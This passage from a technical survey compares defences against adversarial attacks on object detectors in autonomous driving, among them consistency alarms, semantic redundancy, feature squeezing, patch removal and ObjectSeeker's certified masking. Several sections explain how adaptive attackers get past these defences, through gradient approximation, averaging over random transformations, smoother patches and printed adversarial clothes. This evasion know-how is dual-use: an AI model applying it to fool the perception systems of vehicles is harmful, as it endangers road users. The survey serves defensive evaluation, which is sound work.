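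Klingner and colleagues' adaptive attacker knows the networks and the alarm, and tries to spoil the depth and segmentation outputs while keeping the edges consistent. This made almost no difference. At strength 8, the alarm caught 76 or 77 percent of the images, compared with 74 percent when the attacker ignored it. They conclude that white-box knowledge does not allow an attacker to fool their method, but they tried only two settings for the balance between damage and consistency. An attacker also may not need to deceive the alarm, because PGD at strength 4 or below considerably damaged the outputs on KITTI and the alarm missed most of this damage.

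The alarm in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* compares the output of an object detector with that of an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object separately. If the models report N₁ and N₂ objects and M of them match in label and position, the consistency score simplifies to

C = 2M / (N₁ + N₂)

If one model detects ten objects, the other detects eight and six match, C is 0.67. A score below a chosen threshold raises the alarm. The researchers attacked each of eleven models on 1,000 driving images and tested all 30 pairs of a detector and a segmentation model. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen clean image scores higher than a randomly chosen attacked one. Every pair's AUC exceeded 0.85, most exceeded 0.95 and the best reached 0.999.

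The best pairs had similar backbones, between which attacks transfer easily. Both models then fail, but they report different numbers of false objects, with different labels and sizes, so C drops almost to zero. When the backbones differ, one model keeps working fairly well and the contrast with clean images is smaller. This creates a conflict for designers, because voting needs models that do not fail under the same attack, whereas this alarm works best when both fail. One of the best pairs took up 350 megabytes and processed 20 images per second, compared with 643 megabytes and 11 images per second for the hardened Faster R-CNN. However, the hardened network still tries to detect objects under attack, while the alarm only indicates that the detections are unreliable.

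The joint attack on RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN produced an average C of 0.34, well below the 0.91 of clean images, because the two models made different errors. An adaptive attack that also rewarded agreement between the models raised C to 0.52, with mAPs of 0.012 and 0.027. The AUC was still 0.95 at the setting that put the most weight on agreement. If the scores of clean and attacked images were normally distributed with equal variance, that AUC would correspond to detecting about three quarters of the attacked images at a 5 percent false alarm rate.

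These attacks disrupted the whole scene. An attacker who wants to hide one pedestrian has an easier task, because C averages over all objects. In a street with 20 objects, if the detector misses the pedestrian and the segmentation model does not, C is 38/39, or 0.97, which is higher than the average for clean images. If both miss the pedestrian, C is 1. The researchers tested one physical patch that made a detector miss traffic signs, though, and the alarm caught it in real time. To catch an attack that hides one pedestrian in a crowded street, the system would have to compare the models' outputs object by object.

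## One detector run on altered copies of the image

Using several different detectors is expensive because engineers have to train, test and maintain each one. Input diversity needs only one network. Each channel runs the same detector on its own altered copy of the image, for example a mirrored or slightly noisy one, and a voter merges the results. Researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center have built software that works this way, but they designed it to tolerate hardware faults and the network's ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate attacks.

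### Why bit-by-bit comparison stops working

*Hardware faults that matter* (2022) reports that a hardware fault that flips a single bit can make a detector produce more than 100 false boxes in one image, or lose up to about 90 percent of the objects it had found. The program doesn't crash, so the error shows only in the detections.

Classical DMR runs two identical copies and compares their outputs bit by bit. But if both copies use the same defective arithmetic unit, or one disturbance hits both at the same step, they can produce identical wrong bits, which the comparison can't detect. Altering one copy's input changes the numbers that pass through the faulty step, so the two errors will probably differ. It also makes the correct outputs differ, so a bit-by-bit comparison would raise an alarm on every image.

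A detector has no single correct output, since many slightly different boxes and confidences describe the same car equally well. In *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, Caro, Brando and Abella (2024) therefore propose judging outputs by their meaning. Suppose one channel reports a car between pixels 100 and 300 with confidence 0.91, and another between 102 and 301 with confidence 0.88. Although the bits differ, a semantic comparison treats these as the same detection because the class is the same, the IoU is 0.99 if the heights match, and both confidences exceed a threshold of 0.5.

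The tolerance also hides real errors. If the voter matches boxes at an IoU of 0.5, a fault can move a car's box sideways by a third of its width without causing a mismatch. Fault-free channels can also produce a mismatch near the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, if two channels detect the same car with confidences of 0.51 and 0.49, only the first reports it.

Some disagreements matter more than others. Caro, Tabani and colleagues (2023) argue in *An Automotive Case Study on the Limits of Approximation for Object Detection* that missing a small, distant object matters less than missing a close one, and that sporadic misses are irrelevant because driving systems typically average confidence over consecutive frames. The argument about averaging is reasonable for a random fault that lasts one frame, but not for a patch that stays in view.

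### Seventeen transformations and three ways to merge

Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024) is the tool behind the 2024 paper. It runs the detector YOLOv4, with the weights its developers published, in one, two or three channels. The user picks a transformation for each channel, or leaves the image unchanged:

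| Transformation | Default setting |
|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical flip | none |
| Shift left, right, up or down | 5 pixels |
| Rotation in either direction | 0.8, apparently in degrees |
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation of 10 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | limits of 0 and 25 |
| Dropout | 5 percent |
| Gaussian or median blur | window of 5 pixels |
| Sharpening | 3 by 3 filter |
| Gamma correction | 1.5 |
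| Raising pixel values to a power | 0.9 |
| Histogram equalisation | none |

The software undoes flips and shifts in the detected boxes before it merges the results. In an image 640 pixels wide, a horizontal flip moves a car from between pixels 100 and 300 to between 340 and 540, where its box no longer overlaps the original. An uncorrected horizontal shift of 5 pixels would do less harm, because even for a pedestrian only 40 pixels wide, the two boxes would still have an IoU of 0.78.

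A network may fail on a transformed image even when the transformation leaves the correct answer unchanged. For example, a detector trained on upright photographs may well miss an upside-down car. Noise can also disturb a network, as it did in the experiment by Klingner and colleagues. If a channel fails on its altered image when nothing is broken, the vote becomes less reliable.

The tool offers three merging methods, called voting, averaging and maximum. Taking the names at face value, and assuming that a majority vote of two requires both channels and that the confidence threshold of 0.5 applies after merging, they would treat these cases as follows:

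| Case | Confidences | Voting | Averaging | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real object, one of two channels misses it | 0.9, 0 | dropped | dropped (0.45) | kept |
| Real object, one of three channels misses it | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | kept | kept (0.60) | kept |
| The same, with less confident channels | 0.7, 0.7, 0 | kept | dropped (0.47) | kept |
| False object in one of three channels | 0.9, 0, 0 | dropped | dropped (0.30) | kept |

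The example commands for two and three channels all use maximum merging, which corresponds to the affirmative rule. Maximum merging restores objects that a faulty channel loses, but if a flipped bit makes one channel report 100 false boxes, it keeps them all. A majority vote of three channels would remove them. All three methods return a merged list of objects instead of raising an alarm, so each channel in this form of DMR supplies objects that the other misses, whereas classical DMR uses the second channel to detect errors.

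### Testing with random faults

To test the channels, the tool corrupts the result of one random operation in a random layer of the network. By default it does this in one channel at a time, but it can also corrupt the same operation in all channels at once. The second setting matters more because it simulates a common-cause hardware failure, in which identical copies given identical inputs would agree on a wrong answer.

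The test images come from KITTI, a driving dataset, and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. On COCO, the tool merges cars, buses, motorbikes and trucks into one "vehicle" class and detects only vehicles and people. On KITTI, it detects only vehicles. Merging classes raises accuracy in some cases and makes it easier for channels to agree. An attack that made the detector label a car as a truck would therefore not affect the result, but one that made it miss a pedestrian would.

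In their abstract, Caro, Brando and Abella claim that their design tolerates both random hardware faults and "AI model inaccuracies", but they give no figures for either. The second claim needs more evidence because a random fault usually affects one channel, or affects the channels differently, while a mistake the network has learned is present in every channel. Altering the image can correct such a mistake only if the network was close to the right answer.

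The leaf experiment by Casado-García and Heras, which ran one YOLO model on transformed images, gives an idea of the possible gain. Its consensus rule cut total errors by a fifth. More recently, *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies transformations at inference time to improve the trade-off between false detections and missed objects, and to measure the detector's uncertainty.

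Three channels need three passes through the network for every image. Barcelona Supercomputing Center notes that running them at full speed takes three parallel computing units, although the tool can run all three on one graphics processor. Using one processor is cheaper, but if it crashes, every channel stops. Sharing one stored set of weights would save memory, but a flipped bit in a stored weight could damage all three channels. The fault tests don't cover this case because they corrupt calculations, not stored weights.

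Caro, Brando and Abella returned to the subject in a journal article, *Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Function Efficiency* (2025). Their work is part of SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that also produced the gated ensemble by Aldomà and colleagues. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project is developing AI software for safety-critical systems, with case studies in cars, trains and spacecraft that use NVIDIA's Orin computing platform.

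In October 2025, SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released SEMDRLIB, a library that applies user-selected transformations to produce "semantically-identical, yet not bit-identical" results. The package also contains detectors for unusual inputs, outputs and internal activations. These could be useful when the object detector makes the same mistake on every altered copy, because they don't depend on the channels disagreeing.

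### DiverseAV: alternate frames for two copies

In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, Jha, Cui and colleagues obtain different inputs without altering any image. Their system, DiverseAV, runs two copies of the same driving software and alternates camera frames and other sensor data between them. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, but many of their bits differ. For example, if a grey pixel brightens from 95 to 96 in all three colours, 18 of its 24 bits change.

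DiverseAV compares the brake, throttle and steering commands of the two copies, so it needs no rule for matching boxes and ignores errors that don't affect how the car drives. Because each copy processes only half the frames, a processor sized for one copy can run both, though they need twice the memory. Complete duplication would also double the processors.

The drawback of this saving is that each copy receives camera images half as often. Jha and colleagues cite earlier work in which cars could safely reduce their camera rate from 30 to 10 frames per second in many scenarios. They also acknowledge that a permanent fault can occasionally cause both copies to issue similar wrong commands, and that complete duplication on separate hardware would reveal such a fault.

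Jha and colleagues tested DiverseAV in a driving simulator by corrupting the results of processor instructions, either once or every time a certain type of instruction ran. For faults in the graphics processor, 87 percent of alarms concerned errors that endangered the car (a precision of 0.87), and the system caught 87 percent of such errors (a recall of 0.873). It raised no alarms in runs without faults, so the unnecessary alarms must have come from faults that turned out to be harmless. A single copy that looked for sudden jumps in its own commands reached a precision of only 0.17 and a recall of only 0.52.

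These figures apply only to faults in computation. Jha and colleagues explicitly exclude corrupted camera images and errors made by the neural network itself, the two categories closest to an adversarial input. They also assume that a fallback system can bring the car to a safe state after an alarm.

### Metamorphic relations

Altered copies are useful only if the voter has a rule for how the correct outputs should relate to each other. Di Giandomenico, Masetti and colleagues (2025) build a general method on such rules, called metamorphic relations, in *Using Metamorphic Relations in Redundancy-based Fault/Intrusion Tolerance*. A metamorphic relation must hold between a program's outputs when its inputs are related in a known way. For example, mirroring an image should mirror every bounding box.

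Their simplest example uses three separately written programs for the sine function. One receives the original input i, the second π − i and the third π + i. If all are correct, the first output equals the second and is the negative of the third. The voter checks both relations:

- If both hold, it accepts the first output.
- If only one fails, it blames the second or third program, whichever that relation involves, and still accepts the first output.
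- If both fail, it blames the first program and calculates the answer from one of the others.

This reasoning is valid only if at most one program is wrong. To tolerate f wrong programs, the method needs 2f + 1 programs and, in its general form, a relation for every pair of them. That is f(2f + 1) relations, or 10 for two wrong programs and 21 for three. A second version of the method gives all programs the same input but has them calculate different functions, such as sine, cosine and tangent, which the voter can convert into one another.

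Unlike the Barcelona team, Di Giandomenico and colleagues explicitly consider attackers, but theirs is an intruder who breaks into the programs and changes their outputs. They compare the cost of doing so with the cost of defeating ordinary N-version programming. Let breaking into one program cost 1, learning what the programs are supposed to do 0.1, and learning one relation 0.5. To defeat a system that tolerates one fault, the intruder pays

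0.1 + 2 × 1 = 2.1

for the ordinary system, but

0.1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.1

for the version with altered inputs, because all three outputs have to fit together. An intruder who knows which program receives the original input needs to forge only two outputs and learn one relation, which costs 2.6, or 24 percent more than for the ordinary system. If building the system has the same relative prices, the defender's cost rises from 3.1 to 4.6, or by 48 percent. Against a well-informed intruder, then, the extra relations raise the defender's cost by a larger share than the attacker's.

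The calculation does not apply to adversarial images, because someone who puts a patch on a road sign does not break into any program. The system creates all the other inputs from the attacked one. If the detector misses a pedestrian in both the original and the mirrored image, the two lists of boxes are still mirror images of each other, so the relation holds. When two wrong outputs satisfy a relation, Di Giandomenico and colleagues call it a false verification.

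Their only example with images uses a support vector machine, a classifier that scores an image by its similarity to each training image. One relation adds a training image to the input and predicts how the score will change, but it counts only the change in similarity to that training image. The similarities to the others change too, so the relation generally fails even when every program is correct, and the voter would mark working programs as faulty.

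### What a shared network means for an attacker

None of the tests described here used adversarial images. The Barcelona tool injects random faults, DiverseAV's tests corrupt instructions, and the analysis of metamorphic relations is purely theoretical. The SAFEXPLAIN researchers have treated attacks as a separate subject. CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* lists two of the project's papers on attacks. One, a 2025 conference paper by Caro, Brando and Abella, is about using image transformations to mitigate adversarial attacks. The other is about telling attacks apart from natural anomalies. The listing gives no results for either.

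Good results against hardware faults would be weak evidence of protection against attacks. A random fault disturbs one calculation, and altering the input makes the same disturbance unlikely to produce the same error twice. An adversarial input exploits the weights, which are the same in every channel, so the attack only has to survive the transformations and doesn't have to transfer to an unfamiliar network. Researchers have shown that attackers can create adversarial images that survive them.

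Small changes to the image probably provide little protection against a patch, because attackers design patches to work at different sizes and positions. In the tool's three-channel example, one channel receives the original image, another a mirrored copy, and the third a copy shifted by 5 pixels. A patch that fools the first channel will probably fool the shifted one too, and those two channels form a majority. Under maximum merging, hiding an object would also require fooling the mirrored channel, but a single fooled channel would be enough to produce a false detection.

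Whole-image perturbations are more fragile because they depend on the exact values of many pixels. In the tests by Winter and colleagues, resizing the attacked images was enough to restore most of DETR's accuracy. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-Time Transformation Ensembling* reports that combining one model's outputs on transformed copies consistently improved its resistance to several strong attacks, without retraining. Altered copies can therefore give some protection even when they all run through the same network, but how much depends on how well the attack survives the particular transformations.

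An attacker who alters the scene itself faces even less variation from DiverseAV. At 50 kilometres per hour and 30 frames per second, the car moves 46 centimetres between frames, so both copies receive almost the same view of a patch. If the patch causes both to command the same manoeuvre, DiverseAV raises no alarm. It would be more likely to detect tampering with the camera data in only some frames, if one copy received altered frames more often than the other.

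## Image clean-up defences against attackers who know of them

The Barcelona tool alters images for fault tolerance. Security researchers have used many of the same alterations, such as blurring, to erase an attacker's changes before the network processes the image. Some of their systems also compare the network's outputs for the original and cleaned images. These defences often work well against attackers who don't know about them, but most have failed against attackers who do.

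### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argue in *Feature Squeezing* that images contain far more detail than a network needs, and that attackers can use the excess to create adversarial inputs. The defence removes some of this excess detail in two ways.

One is to reduce the colour depth. Images normally store each colour value with 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. For a value v between 0 and 1, squeezing to i bits gives

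round(v × (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

Rounding pixel values to 4 bits turns both 0.53 and 0.55 into 8/15, which removes the 0.02 difference between them. But it turns 0.49 into 7/15 and 0.51 into 8/15, so a change of 0.02 that crosses a rounding boundary more than triples.

The other method is smoothing. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, which removes isolated odd pixels but keeps edges. Non-local smoothing averages each small area with similar areas elsewhere in the image. Median smoothing works best against large changes to a few pixels, while reducing colour depth works best against small changes to many pixels.

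Xu and colleagues then compare the network's class probabilities for the original and the squeezed image. The score is the sum of the absolute differences over all classes, so it ranges from 0 to 2. If there are several squeezers, the system uses the largest score. It rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise outputs the prediction for the original. The method is in effect a DMR check with input diversity.

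They set the threshold so that no more than 5 percent of the clean images used for tuning exceed it. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this gave 1.21. With only three classes (stop sign, speed limit and other), the rule would work like this:

| Image | Probabilities, original | Probabilities, squeezed | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.82, 0.11, 0.07 | 0.16 | accepted |
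| Attacked stop sign | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.40 | rejected |
| Attacked stop sign, less confident error | 0.20, 0.75, 0.05 | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 1.10 | accepted |

In the last row, the network recognises the stop sign in the squeezed copy, but the system still outputs "speed limit". The threshold has to be this high because squeezing also changes the network's predictions for clean photographs.

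Against eleven attacks not designed to evade the defence, the best combinations of squeezers caught 98 percent of successful adversarial inputs on MNIST (handwritten digits), 85 percent on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 86 percent on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the check also rejected 8.3 percent of clean images and caught only 43 percent of the successful FGSM attacks. It needed four passes through the network per photograph, one for the original and three for squeezed copies. Using a squeezed copy alone would take less computation, but 2 by 2 median smoothing lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 69.7 to 65.4 percent.

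### Three combinations of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. Their attacker knows the network, its weights and every defence in place. They tested three combinations:

- Feature squeezing, with reduced colour depth and median smoothing.
- An ensemble of 21 digit classifiers, one trained on all ten digits and 20 specialists trained on subsets. The system has full confidence in an answer only if the general classifier and every specialist covering that digit agree.
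- Three alarms for adversarial inputs, developed separately by other researchers. The system rejects an image if any of them goes off.

The attacks defeated all three. Against the first two, they succeeded on every image tested, and they made the general classifier and all the relevant specialists agree on a false digit chosen at random. The table gives the average change the attacks needed, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes:

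| Combination | Images | No defence | Colour reduction alone | Full combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| 21 classifiers | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three alarms | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

On CIFAR-10, the full squeezing defence appears easier to beat than colour reduction alone. A combined check should be at least as hard to pass as its strongest part, so the attack on colour reduction probably missed smaller changes that would have worked.

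He and colleagues call all these changes small, which fits the photographs better than the digits. A change of 0.601 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each colour value by about 3 of the 255 brightness levels, which is hard to see, whereas 4.76 spread evenly over a digit shifts each pixel by about 43 levels, which is easily visible.

They suggest that combining the three alarms helped so little because attacks transfer between them. Their measurements support this only in part. Inputs made to evade one of the first two alarms evaded the other about half the time and the third more than 90 percent of the time, but inputs made to evade the third evaded the others only about 20 percent of the time. The attack on the full combination targeted all three alarms at once, so it did not depend on transfer.

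Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on MNIST with their own network and a much stricter threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. It succeeded on 68 percent of images when any wrong digit would do, and on 1 percent when no pixel could change by more than 0.3. However, MNIST is the easiest case for feature squeezing because its digits are almost purely black and white. Squeezing barely affects clean images, so the threshold can be about 400 times lower than for colour photographs. Xu and colleagues tested no adaptive attack on colour photographs. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that existing attacks with stronger settings got past the combined check with little visible distortion.

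*ATHENA* (2020) combines several defences by training a separate classifier for each transformation and combining the outputs, for instance by majority vote. It reports that two or three transformations are rarely enough against every kind of attacker, which is discouraging for a TMR system with three altered copies.

### Compression, random resizing and hidden gradients

JPEG compression is meant to remove an attacker's changes by discarding fine detail, while random resizing is meant to disrupt attacks that depend on the exact position of each pixel. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarge an image of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 and place it at a random position in a frame of 331, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. Across four networks, this led to errors on 0.7 to 2.7 percent of the clean images previously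 classified correctly, and it added almost no computing time. One strong iterative attack had fooled the undefended Inception-v3 network on every image, but with random resizing the network classified 97 percent of the attacked images correctly. Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all the patterns at once "computationally impossible".

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* broke both defences, JPEG compression and colour reduction, in 2018. Both round numbers, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient that guides most attacks is zero or undefined. The network is still as easy to fool, but the gradient no longer shows how to change the image. The researchers used an approximate gradient instead and reduced the accuracy of networks defended by compression and related transformations to 0 percent. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR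 2018, a leading machine learning conference, seven relied on hiding gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

Random resizing fails for a different reason. The attacker cannot know which transformation t the system will choose, but can look for a change that raises the error J on average. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇E[J(t(x))] = E[∇J(t(x))]

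An attacker can estimate the average gradient from a few random transformations at each step. Ten samples per step were enough against another randomised defence. At that rate, randomisation makes an attack take about ten times as much computation, far less than one might expect from 12,528 possible patterns, and someone who prints a patch has to do this computation only once. Xie and colleagues had measured 32.8 percent accuracy for random resizing under their strongest attack. Averaging over the transformations reduced this to 0, even though an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten. The network probably responds to all the patterns in much the same way, which would explain both why the defence loses little accuracy on clean images and why averaging defeats it.

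Randomness can still make an attack harder if the possible transformations differ enough. Xu and colleagues randomly varied the brightness cutoff that turns each MNIST pixel black or white, and the adaptive attack's success rate fell from 68 to 17 percent. An attacker who took three cutoffs into account raised the rate to 46.5 percent, but needed larger changes to the images that often made the digits unrecognisable.

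### Removing patches before detection

A patch can change its pixels by any amount, so reducing colour depth or lightly compressing the image barely affects it. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, measured this on ImageNet with a classifier and small patches optimised for each image:

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Patch on 2% of the image (%) | Patch on 4% of the image (%) |
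|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 11.0 | 0.8 |
| Colour reduced to 3 bits | 72.8 | 13.4 | 1.3 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.4 | 18.1 | 2.1 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 60.3 | 53.1 | 43.6 |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 70.6 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 71.1 | 70.9 | 69.4 |

Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) relies on the assumption that a patch contains unusually many sharp changes in brightness. It measures the local contrast g of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 and finds blocks of 15 by 15 pixels where the average contrast exceeds 0.1. It then multiplies each pixel in those blocks by 1 − 2.3g, so a pixel with g = 0.3 keeps 31 percent of its brightness and one with g above about 0.43 turns black.

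The test favoured LGS because the patches were near the edges of the image and seldom covered the object. Patches meant to hide a pedestrian or a road sign are usually on the object, so darkening them also removes part of what the detector has to recognise.

Two later methods, both made for object detectors, look for patches differently. Segment-and-Complete (SAC) marks suspicious pixels with a second network trained on example patches, then fills out the marked region and masks it. It therefore depends on new patches resembling those in its training set. Jedi assumes that patches have high entropy, meaning their pixel values are unusually hard to predict. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes Jedi as locating such areas, completing their outline with another network and painting over them.

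Two recent comparisons measured these defences on detectors. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the time per image and the mAP on clean everyday photographs at an IoU threshold of 0.5. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports average precision (AP) for people carrying patches, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. The attackers in these figures know the detector but ignore the defence.

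| Defence | Clean mAP | Time relative to no defence | AP under attack, mean | AP under attack, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.562 | 1 | 0.307 | – |
| JPEG | 0.537 | 6.7 | – | – |
| LGS | 0.472 | 1.1 | 0.716 | 0.296 |
| SAC | 0.558 | 5.6 | 0.609 | 0.206 |
| Jedi | – | – | 0.589 | 0.190 |

LGS gives the best average protection of the three patch removers but makes detection much worse on clean images, probably because ordinary scenes are full of sharp edges. Running times depend heavily on the implementation. Zheng and colleagues measured 44 milliseconds per image for SAC, 832 for LGS and 3,419 for Jedi. LGS was therefore much slower than SAC in their tests, whereas it is faster in the table. A car moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels 47 metres in the time Jedi took to process one image.

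SAC's performance depends strongly on its training examples. With SAC in place, AP was 0.042 against one type of patch missing from those examples. Retraining SAC on a larger and more varied set, which also lacked that type, raised AP to 0.713.

In adaptive tests by Zheng and colleagues, attackers easily bypassed SAC, and they bypassed LGS by making smoother patches. Jedi was harder to bypass, because lowering a patch's entropy to evade it also makes the patch less effective against the detector. The same trade-off limits attacks on LGS. Wu, Guo and colleagues found that LGS gave no protection against a smoother patch, but this patch fooled the undefended detector only 38 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the original.

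Two newer defences, PAD and DIFFender, also resisted adaptive attacks fairly well. PAD uses a large segmentation model, and DIFFender uses a diffusion model, which generates images from random noise. Zheng and colleagues attribute this resistance to the difficulty of computing useful gradients through such complex or random models. Protection of this kind failed in 2018, so these results are weaker evidence than Jedi's. Both defences are also far too slow for driving, since PAD takes about 32 seconds per image and DIFFender about 12.

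*DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model to regenerate the image, so it doesn't need to cut the patch out, and reports strong robustness to adaptive attacks. The same doubt applies to this result unless the attacks fully accounted for the model's randomness. *PBCAT* (2025), which instead trains the detector on attacked images, reports that clean-up methods can be vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

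### Rules for an honest test

Most of the failed defences had passed their developers' own tests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends stating exactly what the attacker knows and may change, and making a claim that others can check, such as 90 percent accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031. At a minimum, the attacker should know the network's architecture and training method and be able to submit images to it. Artificially limiting the attacker's computing time proves little, because a defence that only slows an attack from one second to ten is no more robust.

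The attack should also be designed after the defence is final, and any later change to the defence requires a new attack. When developers try several attacks, they should count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. If three attacks each fool the network on a different 30 percent of images, the average success rate is 30 percent, but an attacker who can choose among them succeeds on 90 percent.

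Any of these results suggests that a defence is merely hiding its gradients: single-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without access to the network beat those with full access, random search finds adversarial inputs that gradient-based attacks miss, or an attack fails even when it can change the image without limit. The absence of these signs proves little, however. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that defences based on random noise can pass such a checklist even when their apparent robustness comes from hidden gradients.

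Even an adaptive test can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, so they conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need tuning to each defence. An attack on a redundant detector that uses altered copies of the image would have to target every transformation, the network and the merging rule together.

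### The attacker in the street

Defenders can argue that many of these attacks are unrealistic on a road, because the attacks of 2017 and 2018 mostly changed pixels across the whole image. Wu, Guo and colleagues assume that a street attacker cannot do this and has to print, project or place a pattern where the camera will see it. The pattern must then work at different distances, at different angles and in different light. The attacker may also not know which detector or clean-up method a particular car uses.

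Measurements on printed patches partly support this reply. Wu, Guo and colleagues drove towards a stop sign with a patch designed for their undefended detector. The patch had no effect from 20 to 12 metres away. It hid the sign in 78 percent of frames from 12 to 8 metres and in all frames from 8 to 4 metres, then became less effective at closer range. A car that detects the sign early and keeps it in memory could still stop. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 types of printed patches and found that defences that did well on digital images generally did well on the photographs. PAD was an exception because it often misidentified people as patches and masked them.

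Changing views limit an attacker less than they might seem to, because the attacker can optimise a patch over many sizes, angles and lighting conditions, with the same averaging that defeats random resizing. The attacker can also include a known clean-up step in that optimisation. Keeping the clean-up step secret is difficult, because an attacker can buy the same car model and many published defences come with their code. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* reports that one set of printed clothes defeated several defences in the physical world. An attacker with such clothes would not need to know which of those defences a car uses.

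## Masked copies that give a provable guarantee

A defence that withstands every known attack may still fail against the next one, as most image clean-up methods did. Certified defences replace attack tests with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on a given input. One such defence, ObjectSeeker, masks a different part of each of many copies of an image, so that some copies contain no trace of the patch, and runs a detector on every copy. Unlike the small shifts in the Barcelona tool, which leave the patch in every channel, masking removes it completely from some channels, so it no longer matters how well the attack transfers.

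### Masking one side of a line

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends against hiding attacks that use a single patch of unknown shape, size and position. It draws k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it masks everything on one side in one copy and everything on the other side in a second, giving 4k masked copies. An ordinary detector processes these and the original image, so the default of k = 30 takes 121 detector runs per image.

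Suppose an image measures 400 by 400 pixels and k is 3, so the lines are at 100, 200 and 300 pixels in each direction. A car extends from 150 to 350 pixels across and from 200 to 300 pixels down. The attacker puts a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, 1 percent of the image, in the top left corner. Six of the twelve masks cover it:

| Masked part | Visible part of the car |
|---|---|
| Left 100 pixels | all |
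| Left 200 pixels | 75% |
| Left 300 pixels | 25% |
| Top 100 pixels | all |
| Top 200 pixels | all |
| Top 300 pixels | none |

The attacker has no influence on these six copies, and three of them show the whole car.

A patch in the middle of the car is much harder to deal with. If it spans pixels 230 to 270 horizontally and vertically, only two patch-free copies show any of the car, and each shows a quarter of it. More lines help, because a mask can then end closer to the patch. With 30 lines, 13 pixels apart, the best copy shows 77 pixels of the car's 200-pixel width. Xiang and colleagues found little further gain above 30 lines.

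### Merging whole and partial boxes

If the voter kept every box, it would report the same car many times, often with boxes that cover only part of it. IoU is a poor way to recognise these duplicates, since a box around a quarter of the car has an IoU of 0.25 with a box around all of it. ObjectSeeker instead uses intersection over area (IoA), the share of one box that another box covers. In this example, the IoA of the smaller box with the larger is 1, because the larger box covers all of the smaller one.

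The merging has three steps:

- The detector's results on the original image become the base boxes.
- The system deletes a box from a masked copy if a base box of the same class covers more than 60 percent of it. This threshold is called τ.
- It groups the remaining boxes of the same class if one covers at least 90 percent of another, and replaces each group with one box that covers all its members.

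The output contains the base boxes and these merged boxes. When there is no attack, the base box for the car usually deletes all the partial ones, and the output is nearly the same as without the defence. When a patch hides the car in the original image, there is no base box to delete the partial boxes, so they remain and the defence merges them.

Partial views also cause mistakes. If the detector mistakes half a motorbike for a bicycle, the base box cannot remove the wrong box because the two have different classes. Boxes from masked copies therefore need a higher confidence. In one configuration, a threshold of 0.5 for base boxes corresponds to 0.9 for boxes from masked copies.

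### Why an attacker cannot delete the car

An attacker who knows the system could use the patch to create a false base box that causes the merging step to delete the correct boxes. The proof shows that any such base box must itself cover part of the car.

Let b be the car's true box, and let m be a box of the right class from a copy in which the mask covers the whole patch. The patch cannot affect m. If no base box deletes m, the output contains m or a larger box around it. If a base box does delete m, it covers more than τ|m| pixels of m, where |m| is the area of m. At most |m \ b| of those pixels, the part of m outside b, can lie outside the car. In both cases, the output contains a box of the right class that covers more than this share of the car:

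L = (τ|m| − |m \ b|) / |b|

In the example, suppose the detector finds the 150 by 100 pixels of the car that remain visible when the left 200 pixels are masked. Then L = 0.6 × 15,000/20,000 = 0.45, so the output always contains a car box that covers more than 45 percent of the car.

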